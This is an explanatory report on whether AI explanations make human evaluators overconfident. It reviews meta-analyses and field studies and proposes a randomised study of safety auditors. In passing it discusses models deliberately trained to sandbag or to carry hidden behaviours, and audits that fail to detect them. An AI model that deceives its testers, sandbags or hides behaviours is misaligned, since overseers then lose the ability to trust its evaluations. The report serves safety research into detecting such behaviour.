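| 2025 conference paper | Both kinds of advice beat no AI, and reasons brought no further improvement |
| 2026 version | Advice alone improved decisions, but advice with reasons did not |

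The 2025 result comes from Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Wright (2026) reports the newest findings in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. In all three versions, advice with reasons was no improvement over advice alone, but the versions differ on whether it is better than no AI at all.

This disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose advice alone improves decisions by 5 points and advice with reasons improves them by 3, each with a margin of error of 4 points. Only the first gain is statistically significant, but the difference between the two gains is not. A slight change in the analysis or expert ratings could also make the smaller gain significant. Showing that reasons cancel the benefit of advice requires comparing the two conditions directly.

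The newest version also reports that written reasons led screeners to accept more of the AI's recommendations to reject, including wrong ones. As a result, they turned down more applications that an expert panel would have advanced. The researchers say the reasons replaced independent checking. The same pattern might do less damage in a safety team, where wrongly rejecting a model is usually safer than wrongly approving one.

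The 2024 paper counts 72 of its 228 participants as experts: 20 staff members and 52 reviewers and other affiliates. The other 156 included 113 business undergraduates who took part for course credit. Wright describes all 228 as experienced evaluators, which makes the result sound closer to professional practice than it is. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts, but with only 72 experts the study could have missed a moderate difference.

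The applications were real, but each screener had much less responsibility than in the normal process. About 62 people judged each application in the experiment, whereas MIT Solve usually assigns two, who meet if they disagree. The staff, reviewers and some of the students received $15 to $20 for taking part, and the undergraduates received credit. The experiment is therefore better evidence about realistic material and time pressure than about high stakes.

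The 2025 paper attributes the increased reliance partly to the mental load of rapid screening, but everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how much they would rely on the AI with more time. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company's summary of the newest version, says the researchers want to test later stages of evaluation, where people have more information and stronger reasons to verify the AI's advice. Those conditions would be closer to the ones a safety team works under.

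### Allocating stock at a fashion company

Employees with real responsibility may use an explanation to reject good advice. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, report a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, where employees decided how many products to send to each store. They used either a model whose workings they could understand or one whose workings they couldn't, and the two models performed about equally well.

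When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't understand, and they performed better with it. DeStefano and colleagues then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They concluded that employees sometimes rejected the understandable model's recommendations because they overestimated how well they understood it. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting.

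The manager expects explanations to make people follow wrong advice, but these employees seem to have become overconfident in their own corrections. The risk could be greater for a safety team, whose members know how their tools work and have reasons ready for ignoring what the tools report. The investigators in the sandbagging audit discounted correct warnings from their own probes, though they had reason to doubt the probes, which had also raised false alarms.

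The experiment compared two models rather than the same recommendations with and without reasons, so it can't cleanly isolate the effect of explanations. The interviews suggest that employees may have trusted the opaque model partly because respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. If so, part of its advantage came from their involvement rather than from the lack of an explanation. A company that replaced its understandable tools with opaque ones without involving such colleagues could lose performance.

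The result also applies only to decisions that felt highly uncertain. Still, these employees were doing their own jobs, with stock that the company had to sell, so the study is good evidence that professional responsibility doesn't guarantee better use of an understandable model. It is no evidence that responsibility makes people more gullible.

### What a small bonus leaves out

Explanations misled medical students who were paid to be accurate, so overreliance isn't only a result of having nothing at stake. How much professional responsibility would change it is unknown, because the experiments that varied the reward for accuracy used online participants and students, and the studies of working professionals didn't vary the stakes. The manager therefore can't dismiss the crowd result by assuming that people will be careful when it matters, but also can't assume that the effect will be the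 same size.

A bonus of a few dollars also differs in kind from professional responsibility. It rewards each answer separately, and participants can forget a mistake when the session ends. Professionals' mistakes can harm other people and damage their own reputation for years. These consequences could lead professionals to check more carefully, or to make decisions that are easy to defend afterwards, depending on how their organisation assigns blame. Raising the bonus in a crowd experiment to $100 wouldn't reproduce either effect.

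Professionals may also use the same tool for years. Someone who allocates stock can eventually compare shipments with sales and learn when to distrust a model, which a study participant can't do in an hour. Feedback helps less when errors are rare. Someone whose tool is wrong once in 100 cases could easily see 50 right answers in a row and get no practice at recognising its mistakes. Safety teams often work without feedback, so they have even less opportunity to practise.

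Shared review can catch some of the mistakes that a persuasive explanation causes. Suppose each reviewer would accept a particular wrong recommendation 60% of the time. Two reviewers who judge independently would both accept it only 36% of the time, and another 48% of the time they would disagree and have a reason to look again. But if both read the same convincing explanation first, they may make the same mistake, and in the worst case the error rate stays at 60%. An experiment on people working alone could therefore overstate the problem for a team whose members form separate opinions, and would be a better guide to one whose members all start from the same report.

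*Better Together* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence from decisions with serious consequences. In its field experiment, child protection professionals used an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. Disparities in investigations by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status were smaller than the researchers estimate they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone. The professionals evidently departed from its advice in ways that made the decisions fairer. However, the experiment didn't test explanations, so it can't show whether persuasive written reasons would have made the professionals depart from the advice less often.

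## Deciding how much weight the findings can bear for a safety team

The manager started with one finding about crowdworkers, and the checks so far have turned up conflicting results. Four meta-analyses are relevant to the manager's question. Each combines the results of many studies into an average, but these averages are less useful for a safety team than they look.

### What the pooled studies found

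Two of the meta-analyses isolate the effect of explanations by comparing people who saw an AI's advice as well as an explanation with people who saw only the advice. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 such comparisons from six articles, with 999 participants. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 68 comparisons, with 7,706 participants.

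The other two concern whether people and AI do better together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. The same team then built a self-updating version of the analysis, in which AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results for generative AI, from 420 papers.

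| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Results pooled | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Advice with explanations vs advice alone | 11 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag, 2026 | Advice with explanations vs advice alone | 68 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI vs people alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI vs people alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
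| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI vs the better of the two alone | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI vs the better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The effects are in standard deviations of individual scores. In the 11 comparisons from 2022, the standard deviation of people's accuracy ranged from about 5 to 12 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 is roughly one point of accuracy. On average, AI advice helps people a good deal, and explanations add very little to that benefit.

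Even that small addition is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, or how likely flaws in its design or reporting were to have distorted the result. The average effect of explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk ones, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average falls to 0.07, with a confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.15.

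Two of the 11 "explanations" in the 2022 average were only confidence scores. The largest benefit, 1.36, comes from a diabetes experiment that contributed 15 people with explanations and 8 without. The average also includes the meal experiment, which had an effect of 0.50.

The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues differ on whether explanations and the type of participant matter. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The shortfall was 0.25 in experiments with explanations and 0.21 in those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, and crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

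The newer result is weak evidence that explanations help. It compares different experiments, so the ones with explanations may also have had a better AI or a more suitable task. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the differences as ideas for future experiments. The result for crowdworkers concerns AI help with or without explanations.

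Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that whether people or the AI were better at the task made a much larger difference, though this factor gets less attention. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. They illustrate this with experiments that shared a design, a participant pool and an AI accuracy of 73%. People who could spot fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time reached 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy it. People who could identify birds 81% of the time reached 90%.

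A safety team could be in either position. In Anthropic's audit, the researcher outperformed the automated auditor, as the bird-watchers outperformed their AI. A team facing a well-hidden behaviour may be more like the people reading hotel reviews, who had too little skill at the task to know when the tool was wrong. The average result for "experts" doesn't show which case applies.

All four meta-analyses pool measures of performance, so none tests whether explanations make people overconfident. An average near zero could also hide changes that cancel out. Schemmer and colleagues checked the articles in their meta-analysis for signs of this. Several of these articles found that explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, but only the meal experiment found that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

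### Why a precise average can be a poor forecast

A confidence interval shows how precisely the studies have pinned down their average. The manager wants to know something else, which is what would happen in one new group. For that, statisticians use a prediction interval, which also takes into account how much the effect varies from study to study:

Confidence interval = average ± 2 × SE

Prediction interval = average ± 2 × √(SE² + τ²)

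Here SE is the standard error of the average, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. A study's true effect is the one it would find with unlimited participants.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 studies have an average effect of 0.10, a standard error of 0.05 and a τ of 0.25. The confidence interval is 0.00 to 0.20, which looks like a small but fairly reliable benefit. The prediction interval is

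0.10 ± 2 × √(0.05² + 0.25²) = −0.41 to 0.61

Explanations could therefore substantially harm or help the next group. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the chance of harm is about 35%.

More studies would hardly narrow this range. With 4,000 studies instead of 40, the standard error would shrink to 0.005 and the confidence interval would run from 0.09 to 0.11, but the prediction interval would still run from −0.40 to 0.60. The remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between groups, tasks and tools. Researchers can reduce it only by finding out what causes those differences.

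The published figures show the same pattern. Schemmer and colleagues give a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74 for the effect of explanations, about three times as wide as their confidence interval. The 2024 analysis of people and AI reports an average effect of −0.23, which is clearly below zero, but its τ² of 1.19 gives a range of about −2.4 to 2.0 by the formula above. That range includes both large losses and large gains.

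Haag's results are harder to interpret. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a prediction interval of about −0.4 to 0.5, but five unusual results account for most of the variation. Without them, the interval shrinks to about −0.1 to 0.3. If those five came from faulty experiments, explanations have only a small effect on accuracy in almost all settings. But if they came from unusual tasks or tools, leaving them out removes the cases most relevant to someone whose own task is unusual.

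Even the wide range applies only if the new group is like a random draw from the same pool as the groups already studied. January temperatures in forty Norwegian towns give a sensible range for another Norwegian town, but not for Lagos. Neither the 2022 analysis nor Haag includes a safety team. The 2022 analysis contains only online studies of people recruited through platforms. Haag includes only tasks where people choose between fixed answers, and excludes experiments in which people predict what a model will do, which is close to an auditor's job.

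No formula shows how much wider the range should be for a safety team, so it is a matter of judgement about the task, the measures, the people, the working conditions and the stakes. A paper's confident wording doesn't help with that judgement, since Peters and Carman found no sign that quantitative studies with broader conclusions had larger samples.

### Five claims and their grades

The same doubts damage some claims far more than others. The grades below reflect the evidence as of early December 2026.

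| Claim | Grade | Result that would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy | Strong | Careful repeats of the main experiments find no rise in confidence |
| They do this in safety teams | Plausible, untested | Auditors randomly assigned a tool are, or clearly aren't, more overconfident than auditors without it |
| The effect is as large in safety teams as in published studies | Unsupported | Several teams show an effect of similar size, on the same scale |
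| One explanation method is safer than another | Weak | The same method leads to fewer confident mistakes across different models and hidden behaviours |
| Expertise protects against the effect | Mixed | Experienced auditors and newcomers examine the same models with the same tools, and their calibration differs or doesn't |

One sound experiment would be enough to show that explanations can raise people's confidence without making their judgements more accurate, and there are several. Explanations, or longer versions of them, raised confidence with no detectable improvement in judgement among Steyvers and colleagues' online participants, among medical students who received wrong advice, and among fraud analysts with two of three explanation methods. These participants have little in common, so it is hard to attribute the result to one kind of person or task.

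Two experiments from 2026 provide weaker evidence than they seem to. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of hard questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants. The significance test for confidence covers all three stages together, so much of the rise may have come from seeing the AI's answer rather than its explanation.

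The other experiment shows that the effect isn't universal. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow the AI more, largely when it was wrong, but their accuracy and the calibration of their confidence stayed about the same. An explanation can apparently change what people do without making them more overconfident, so a study of reliance can't replace a study of confidence.

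The closest evidence on whether the effect occurs in safety teams is mixed. Kaur and colleagues' data scientists trusted their tools too much, and the team in the sandbagging audit was badly overconfident, but neither study had a comparison group without tools. In the skin study, written reasons improved physicians' calibration, so the effect can run in the opposite direction among professionals. Auditors read the same kind of persuasive prose and rarely learn whether they were right, so it would be surprising if they were immune to overconfidence. However, this inference rests on similarity, and a single good experiment on auditors would outweigh it.

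The published studies don't agree on an effect size that a safety team could apply to its own work. Among the three fraud analysts, the rise in "I'm sure" ratings was about four times as large with LIME as with SHAP. The medical students stated probabilities instead, and a change in those can't be compared with a change in how often people choose "I'm sure". The studies therefore don't support an estimate such as "about ten points of overconfidence" for a safety team. The true effect could be zero. It could also be larger than anything in the literature, because an auditor may spend days building a case around a tool's first suggestion.

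Haag's averages don't establish which type of explanation is safest. The average effect on accuracy is 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and only the first is significantly above zero. But if the three types were equally effective, differences this large would still arise by chance about half the time. The averages also measure only accuracy, and a method that improves accuracy overall could still produce more confident mistakes.

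Rankings have changed even when the people or the tools stayed the same, as with the fraud analysts' opinions of LIME and the tools in AuditBench. A team can still reject a tool that fails a direct test, without a user study.

The effect of expertise seems to depend on what people are experts in. Practice at the task seems to help, as the comparison of physicians with medical students suggested. The evidence on AI knowledge is less encouraging, given the results for data scientists and for the people who put too much faith in a robot's numbers. The 2024 meta-analysis found identical averages for experts and non-experts, but this result is inconclusive. The interval for experts runs from −0.51 to 0.04, which is wide enough to allow a sizeable difference in either direction, and these figures concern performance, not confidence. Safety researchers know a lot about AI, but few have had much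 practice at audits where they later learned the right answer.

### The argument over interpretability

These studies also come up in a wider argument about whether AI developers should rely on interpretability, the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Safety researchers most often discuss mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a model's internal workings.

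Critics fear that explainable AI will produce false confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, though written by researchers in the field, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using these methods for safety. *Position*, which analysed 617 XAI papers, cites Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists as part of its evidence that explanation methods are unreliable or that people misuse them. The worry is reasonable, because a safety team that reads a convincing account of a model's inner workings may stop looking for problems.

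Defenders answer that auditors treat a tool's explanation as a hypothesis to check, rather than simply taking its advice. If a tool indicates that a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, an auditor can suppress the internal signal for "this is a test" and see whether the behaviour changes. Crowdworkers looking at a heatmap can't run this kind of check, so experiments on them may exaggerate the danger.

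How good this answer is depends on how often a wrong explanation would pass the test. Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being right before the test, and a right explanation passes 90% of the time. If a wrong one passes 40% of the time, then after a pass

P(right) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 69%

Testing makes explanations more trustworthy, but people can still misjudge how much a test has proved. Suppose a wrong explanation passes a test only 5% of the time, and passing justifies 95% confidence in the explanation. An auditor who is just as confident after an easier test, which wrong explanations pass more often, is overconfident.

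It is also unclear how often people test explanations at all. *Position* includes a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight either hadn't tested whether their explanations were faithful (consistent with what the model does) or had assumed they were. When choosing a method, 18 were influenced by ease of use or good documentation and 10 by rigorous research. Still, 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful.

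These 34 people weren't on safety teams, whose members may be much more careful. The paper also mainly criticizes methods presented as useful to particular people, and exempts research on model internals aimed at scientific understanding. That exemption covers a laboratory study of how a model adds numbers. It is harder to apply once a team uses the same technique to decide whether to release a model, because the technique then has users and a purpose.

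Even researchers who test their explanations usually don't test confidence. Of the 617 papers, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. A faithful explanation can still mislead a reader who thinks it covers more of the model than it does. For example, someone might correctly identify the mechanism behind one kind of deception and wrongly conclude that the model has no other mechanism for deception.

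Defenders have a better argument when they ask what the team would use instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that safety measures based on behaviour alone can create false confidence and can fail against a model that deceives its testers. In the sandbagging audit, conversations misled the investigators more than their probes did. A critic therefore has to show that interpretability tools make a team more overconfident than its other evidence does, which no experiment on crowdworkers has tested. But the survey also acknowledges that current interpretability methods may be unsuitable or insufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss, so the weaknesses of behavioural testing don't show that interpretability works.

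### What doubt about the studies proves

Even when there is good reason to think that results from crowdworkers don't apply to safety teams, this isn't evidence that safety teams are well calibrated. Suppose a manager thought there was a 50% chance that explanation tools make the team overconfident, then raised this to 65% after reading the crowd studies. If the manager later decides the studies are irrelevant, the estimate should return to 50%. Lowering it to 10% would require evidence that auditors' confidence matches their accuracy. The only direct evidence comes from one researcher who did well on easy targets and one team whose probabilities were worse than always answering 50%.

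The lack of studies on safety teams also gives critics no evidence that the teams are overconfident. Having many crowd experiments doesn't make up for this lack if they all differ from an audit in the same ways.

Both sides also have to apply their doubts to results they like. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance (following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People didn't measurably lose their ability to override wrong advice, but the explanations weren't shown to help them tell right advice from wrong. Anyone who rejects the data scientists' results because auditing is different can't cite this experiment, or the factory workers who did better with heatmaps, as proof that explanations are safe for auditors.

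Even proof that the tools make the team overconfident wouldn't be enough to justify the manager's plan to remove them. For example, if the team audited 100 dangerous models, the tools might reveal 10 that it would otherwise have missed, but falsely reassure it into clearing 4 that it would otherwise have caught. Removing the tools would then let 6 more dangerous models through, even though the tools do make the team overconfident. If the two numbers were swapped, removing the tools would stop 6 more. Nobody has measured either number for a real team.

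The crowd findings are still enough to justify easy precautions. Team members could write down their own probability that a model is dangerous before they open a tool's report, and again after they read it. This takes a few minutes and is worth doing even if the effect is much smaller in safety teams than elsewhere. The skin study gives some reason to expect a benefit, since physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more. Comparing the two probabilities would also show how much each report changed the reader's estimate, though not whether it made the estimate more accurate.

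## Designing a study whose results would carry over

An auditor who writes down a probability before and after reading a tool's report has already carried out most of an experiment. If enough auditors did this, using the tool on some models and not on others, their manager would learn whether the tool makes them overconfident.

### Naming the task and the expected use

Jessica Hullman argues in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name the task it improves and describe how they expect people to use it. Otherwise, when a study finds no benefit, nobody can tell whether the explanation was poor or no explanation could have helped with the task.

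For a safety team, the task could be to estimate the probability that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, then clear the model, hold it back or ask for more time. Auditors could use the tool as defenders of interpretability describe, by testing whatever it suggests. An experiment that didn't let them run those tests would not evaluate the tool fairly.

*Explanations are a Means to an End*, which Hullman co-wrote, recommends checking how much an explanation could help before testing it on people. In one demonstration, a language model played an auditor who had to decide whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. The simulated auditor saw between one and five features that a tool had found in that other model's internal activity. One feature didn't improve its accuracy, and five improved it by 4 percentage points. An ideal user would have gained almost nothing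 from the fourth and fifth features and much more from the first three, so the simulated auditor left a lot of information unused.

A check like this can end a study of usefulness early, because nobody can find a hidden behaviour from output that contains no trace of it. A study of overconfidence would still have to continue, because an uninformative tool could make auditors unjustifiably more confident.

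### Choosing the models

The organisers need models whose hidden behaviour they know. Sheshadri and colleagues released the AuditBench models, but working auditors may have read the list of behaviours, so models with new behaviours would be safer. The organisers also have to confirm that each model has its intended behaviour. Taylor and colleagues required every sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a password that unlocked the hidden ability.

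Some of the models in the study should be harmless. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read a model's answers to 50 direct questions, then described the model's hidden behaviour or concluded that it had none. For an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour, the auditor reached the right conclusion only 8% of the time. It usually invented a goal, such as maximising user engagement. Other ways of questioning the model raised the figure to about 50%.

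If every model in a study had a hidden behaviour, an auditor who always put the probability of one at 99% would look skilled, with a nearly perfect Brier score. If half the models were harmless, the same answers would score 0.49, about twice as bad as always answering 50%. The organisers shouldn't tell auditors what share is harmless, because auditors could then guess from the share alone.

The way the organisers plant a behaviour also matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the training method strongly affected how easily four interpretability techniques revealed the quirk. Quirks were often harder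 to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training data than when they added them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's output.

If a study trains its models with only one method, confidence in a tool could look justified only because that method leaves obvious traces. Using several methods guards against this. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measurable signs of realism that correlate with how easily a model can be audited, but warns that developers could optimise for these signs without making the model more realistic.

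The organisers could also include a few behaviours that nobody planted, and use prompt edits like those in *Would this change your answer?* to get a correct answer to grade against.

### Running the audits

The participants should be people who audit models for a living, preferably at several organisations. The organisers should record their experience before assigning them to conditions. Each audit would then have four steps:

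1. The auditor investigates the model without the tool for a fixed time and writes down a probability that it is dangerous.
2. The auditor continues with the tool, with a placebo tool or with neither, according to a random schedule.
3. When the time is up, the auditor writes down a second probability.
4. The auditor clears the model, holds it back or chooses "investigate further", which uses up part of a limited allowance of extra hours.

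Auditors without a tool need the same total time as those with one, or the effect of extra time could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. The placebo can be a genuine report about a different model, in the same format. Since auditors would believe the report was about the model they were auditing, the organisers need approval from an ethics board and should explain the deception afterwards.

Three conditions can be ordered six ways, so 24 auditors would allow four per order. The models should also rotate so that each appears equally often in every condition. In the fraud and sleep studies, each condition had its own cases, so an explanation could have seemed better only because its cases were easier.

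The time limit should match the time the team has in its real work. Taylor and colleagues allowed 8 person-hours per model in their practice game and 32 in the first round of the real game. Auditors should give their second probability before they choose whether to investigate further, so that the choice doesn't leave gaps in the data. The choice is also informative, because auditors made overconfident by a tool would probably ask for extra time less often on the models they have misjudged.

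Asking auditors for a first probability may itself protect them. The organisers could measure this by skipping that question in a random half of the audits.

Updating the auditors' AI agents during the study could change the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version of any AI system in a trial and recording how participants use it. It also warns about contamination, which would happen here if an auditor with the tool shared its findings with a colleague who didn't have it.

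### Scoring the probabilities

The organisers can grade each probability with the Brier score, where lower is better. An auditor who gives an 80% probability that a harmless model is dangerous scores 0.8², or 0.64.

Like the payments to the medical students, the score rewards honesty. Suppose an auditor believes that a model is 70% likely to be dangerous. If they say so, they can expect a score of

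0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If they exaggerate and say 95%, the expected score worsens to 0.27. The rule for winning the sandbagging audit did the opposite.

The Brier score alone isn't enough to answer the manager's question, because it combines accuracy and confidence. In an invented example, auditors without the tool are 70% confident in every verdict and right 65% of the time. With the tool, they are 90% confident and right 80% of the time. Their Brier score improves from 0.23 to 0.17 even though they are more overconfident, with the gap between their confidence and accuracy doubling from 5 percentage points to 10.

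The main outcome should therefore be the gap, reported with the Brier score to show whether the auditors' probabilities improved overall. A team might reasonably keep a tool that worsened the gap but improved the Brier score.

### How many auditors the study needs

Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5) in auditors' overconfidence. If different people work with and without the tool, the sample-size formula from the first section, written out in full, gives

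People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.25 ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The study would need 126 auditors in total.

If each auditor works under both conditions, the organisers can subtract one score from the other. Someone who is confident about everything is confident with and without the tool, so much of the variation between people cancels out. How much depends on r, the correlation between each person's two scores:

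People in total = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With r = 0.7 this gives 19, or about 20 after a correction for small samples.

The trial guidelines are stricter. For new claims about the effects of AI, they recommend accepting a 0.5% risk of a false positive and planning to detect a difference of only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The table gives the results of the same formulas, before any small-sample correction.

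| Risk of a false alarm | Difference to detect | Separate groups | Same people, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 63 per group | 19 in total |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 107 per group | 32 in total |
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 167 per group | 50 in total |
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 296 per group | 89 in total |

Testing whether the tool affects newcomers more than experienced auditors would take about four times as many people, according to the guidelines.

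A correlation of 0.7 is also optimistic if each auditor examines only a few models. Suppose auditors' true overconfidence varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each verdict is either right or wrong, so if auditors are right 70% of the time, chance adds a standard deviation of about 46 points per model. With three models per condition, chance variation outweighs the differences between auditors, and the two scores correlate at only about 0.13. The study would then need about 55 auditors and could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Reaching a correlation of 0.7 would take about 49 models per condition.

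If 55 auditors each spent eight hours on each of nine models (three per condition), the study would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's full-time work. That's expensive, but a group of AI developers could afford it, and they would probably have more trouble finding 55 auditors.

### Learning and carry-over

Another drawback of using the same people twice is that one condition can affect the next. Auditors get better with practice. Balancing the order of the conditions spreads that improvement evenly across them, but it doesn't remove carry-over, where a tool's effect persists after the auditor stops using it.

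Suppose a tool raises overconfidence by 10 points, and half of that rise persists in later audits without it. Auditors who start without the tool show the full 10-point difference, but those who start with it show only 5, so the study's average is 7.5. A placebo can also affect later audits with the real tool, because an auditor who spots one useless report may distrust the real ones that follow.

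The organisers can reduce carry-over by leaving a few weeks between conditions, using different hidden behaviours in each, and withholding the right answers until the end. They can also compare auditors in their first condition only, before anything has carried over. But with 20 people split between two conditions, that comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, so it can supplement the main analysis but not replace it.

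### Registering the analysis and its scope

Before collecting data, the organisers should publish their analysis plan, including the main outcome, the rules for excluding participants and the treatment of unfinished audits. Otherwise, they could try several reasonable analyses and report the most striking result. The choice of analysis can greatly affect the result. The trial guidelines cite a project in which researchers reanalysed published data from the social and behavioural sciences. They reached the same general conclusion as the original paper in 74% of cases, but only 34% of their estimates closely matched the original.

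The plan should also state for whom the result is supposed to hold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for this. Filled in with invented numbers, it might read:

"The study followed auditors with at least a year's experience at three AI developers through six weeks of day-long audits of models with planted behaviours. Access to the tool raised their overconfidence by 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 14) compared with equal time without it. Claims about behaviours that arise on their own, or about later versions of the tool, need more evidence."

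A manager who read this sentence would know at once whether it covered their own team.

If the study's organisers built the tool or work for the company that did, they should say so, and ideally someone else should grade the results. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies. But most of the advice here comes from fields with a long history of trials, so it is a reasonable place to start.

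### Cheaper stages before the full study

Cheaper studies can remove many problems before the organisers use up any auditor's time.

| Stage | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Language models as participants | Which conditions look worth testing, and whether the materials contain obvious flaws | Whether people react the same way |
| Simulated users built from simple rules | Which explanations contain the right information for a task | Confidence, effort and trust |
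| Crowdworker pilot | Whether people understand the instructions, and whether the effect can occur | Its direction and size among auditors |
| Short task designed with auditors | Its direction among professionals, and how much their scores vary | Whether it survives in a full audit |

Crowdworkers can read a short report about a model and give a probability, though they can't audit the model. A pilot with them would show whether readers mistake the placebo for a real report and whether the cases are too easy or too hard.

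In the short task, an auditor could have 20 minutes to judge a packet containing 20 conversations with a model and a tool's report. Auditors should help design the packets because they know what a packet must contain to resemble their work, just as the dental specialists knew what the photographs left out. Fifty packets would take an auditor about 17 hours, compared with 400 hours for fifty day-long audits, so this stage can include enough packets to largely remove the effect of luck on the results. It would also provide the correlation and standard deviation needed to plan the full study.

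Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, recommend measuring people's perceived and actual understanding of a system separately, then comparing the two. In the packet task, auditors could rate their understanding of the tool and then interpret a few sample outputs. If the auditors who overrate their understanding are also the most overconfident about models, training might help more than removing the tool.

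### Simulated users

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tests whether simulated users can be used to predict which explanations will help real ones. In its system, XAIsim2real, the simulated user is a small decision tree that learns a task from ten examples with explanations, then answers new questions. The paper compares explanations with different properties, such as being faithful to the model or using few features.

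The simulation predicted 17 differences between explanations. The researchers then recruited 287 people on Prolific for matching tasks about the health of imaginary aliens, and 156 passed the comprehension checks. Seven of the 17 held for all participants, 13 held for the better-performing half, and none clearly reversed.

This is promising for choosing what to test, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A typical condition had ten participants, too few to confirm moderate differences, and the researchers tested only for differences in the predicted direction. They also chose many of the test questions because the simulated user had answered them correctly with the best explanation and incorrectly with the others. They decided to analyze the better-performing half of participants after seeing that participants fell into two clusters. When participants worked under time pressure, as auditors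 often do, none of the five predicted differences held for the whole group.

The simulation also can't represent overconfidence. The decision tree gives answers with no level of confidence attached, and the tasks were impossible without the explanation, so participants had little chance to ignore it. For an auditing study, a similar simulation could help researchers choose between two versions of a tool's report, but it couldn't show which version makes people overconfident.

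### Language models as participants

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, with and without written explanations. The models made 2,730 judgements in five experiments, and explanations didn't detectably improve accuracy in any of them.

One experiment included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. The models had to estimate how far off each forecast was and rate their confidence out of 5.

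| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Placebo explanation | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The models were significantly more confident with real explanations than with none. The rise with placebos narrowly missed significance, and the difference between real explanations and placebos could easily be chance. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. The results fit that conclusion, but the rise was only 0.14 points, and the other four experiments showed little or no rise from the explanations themselves.

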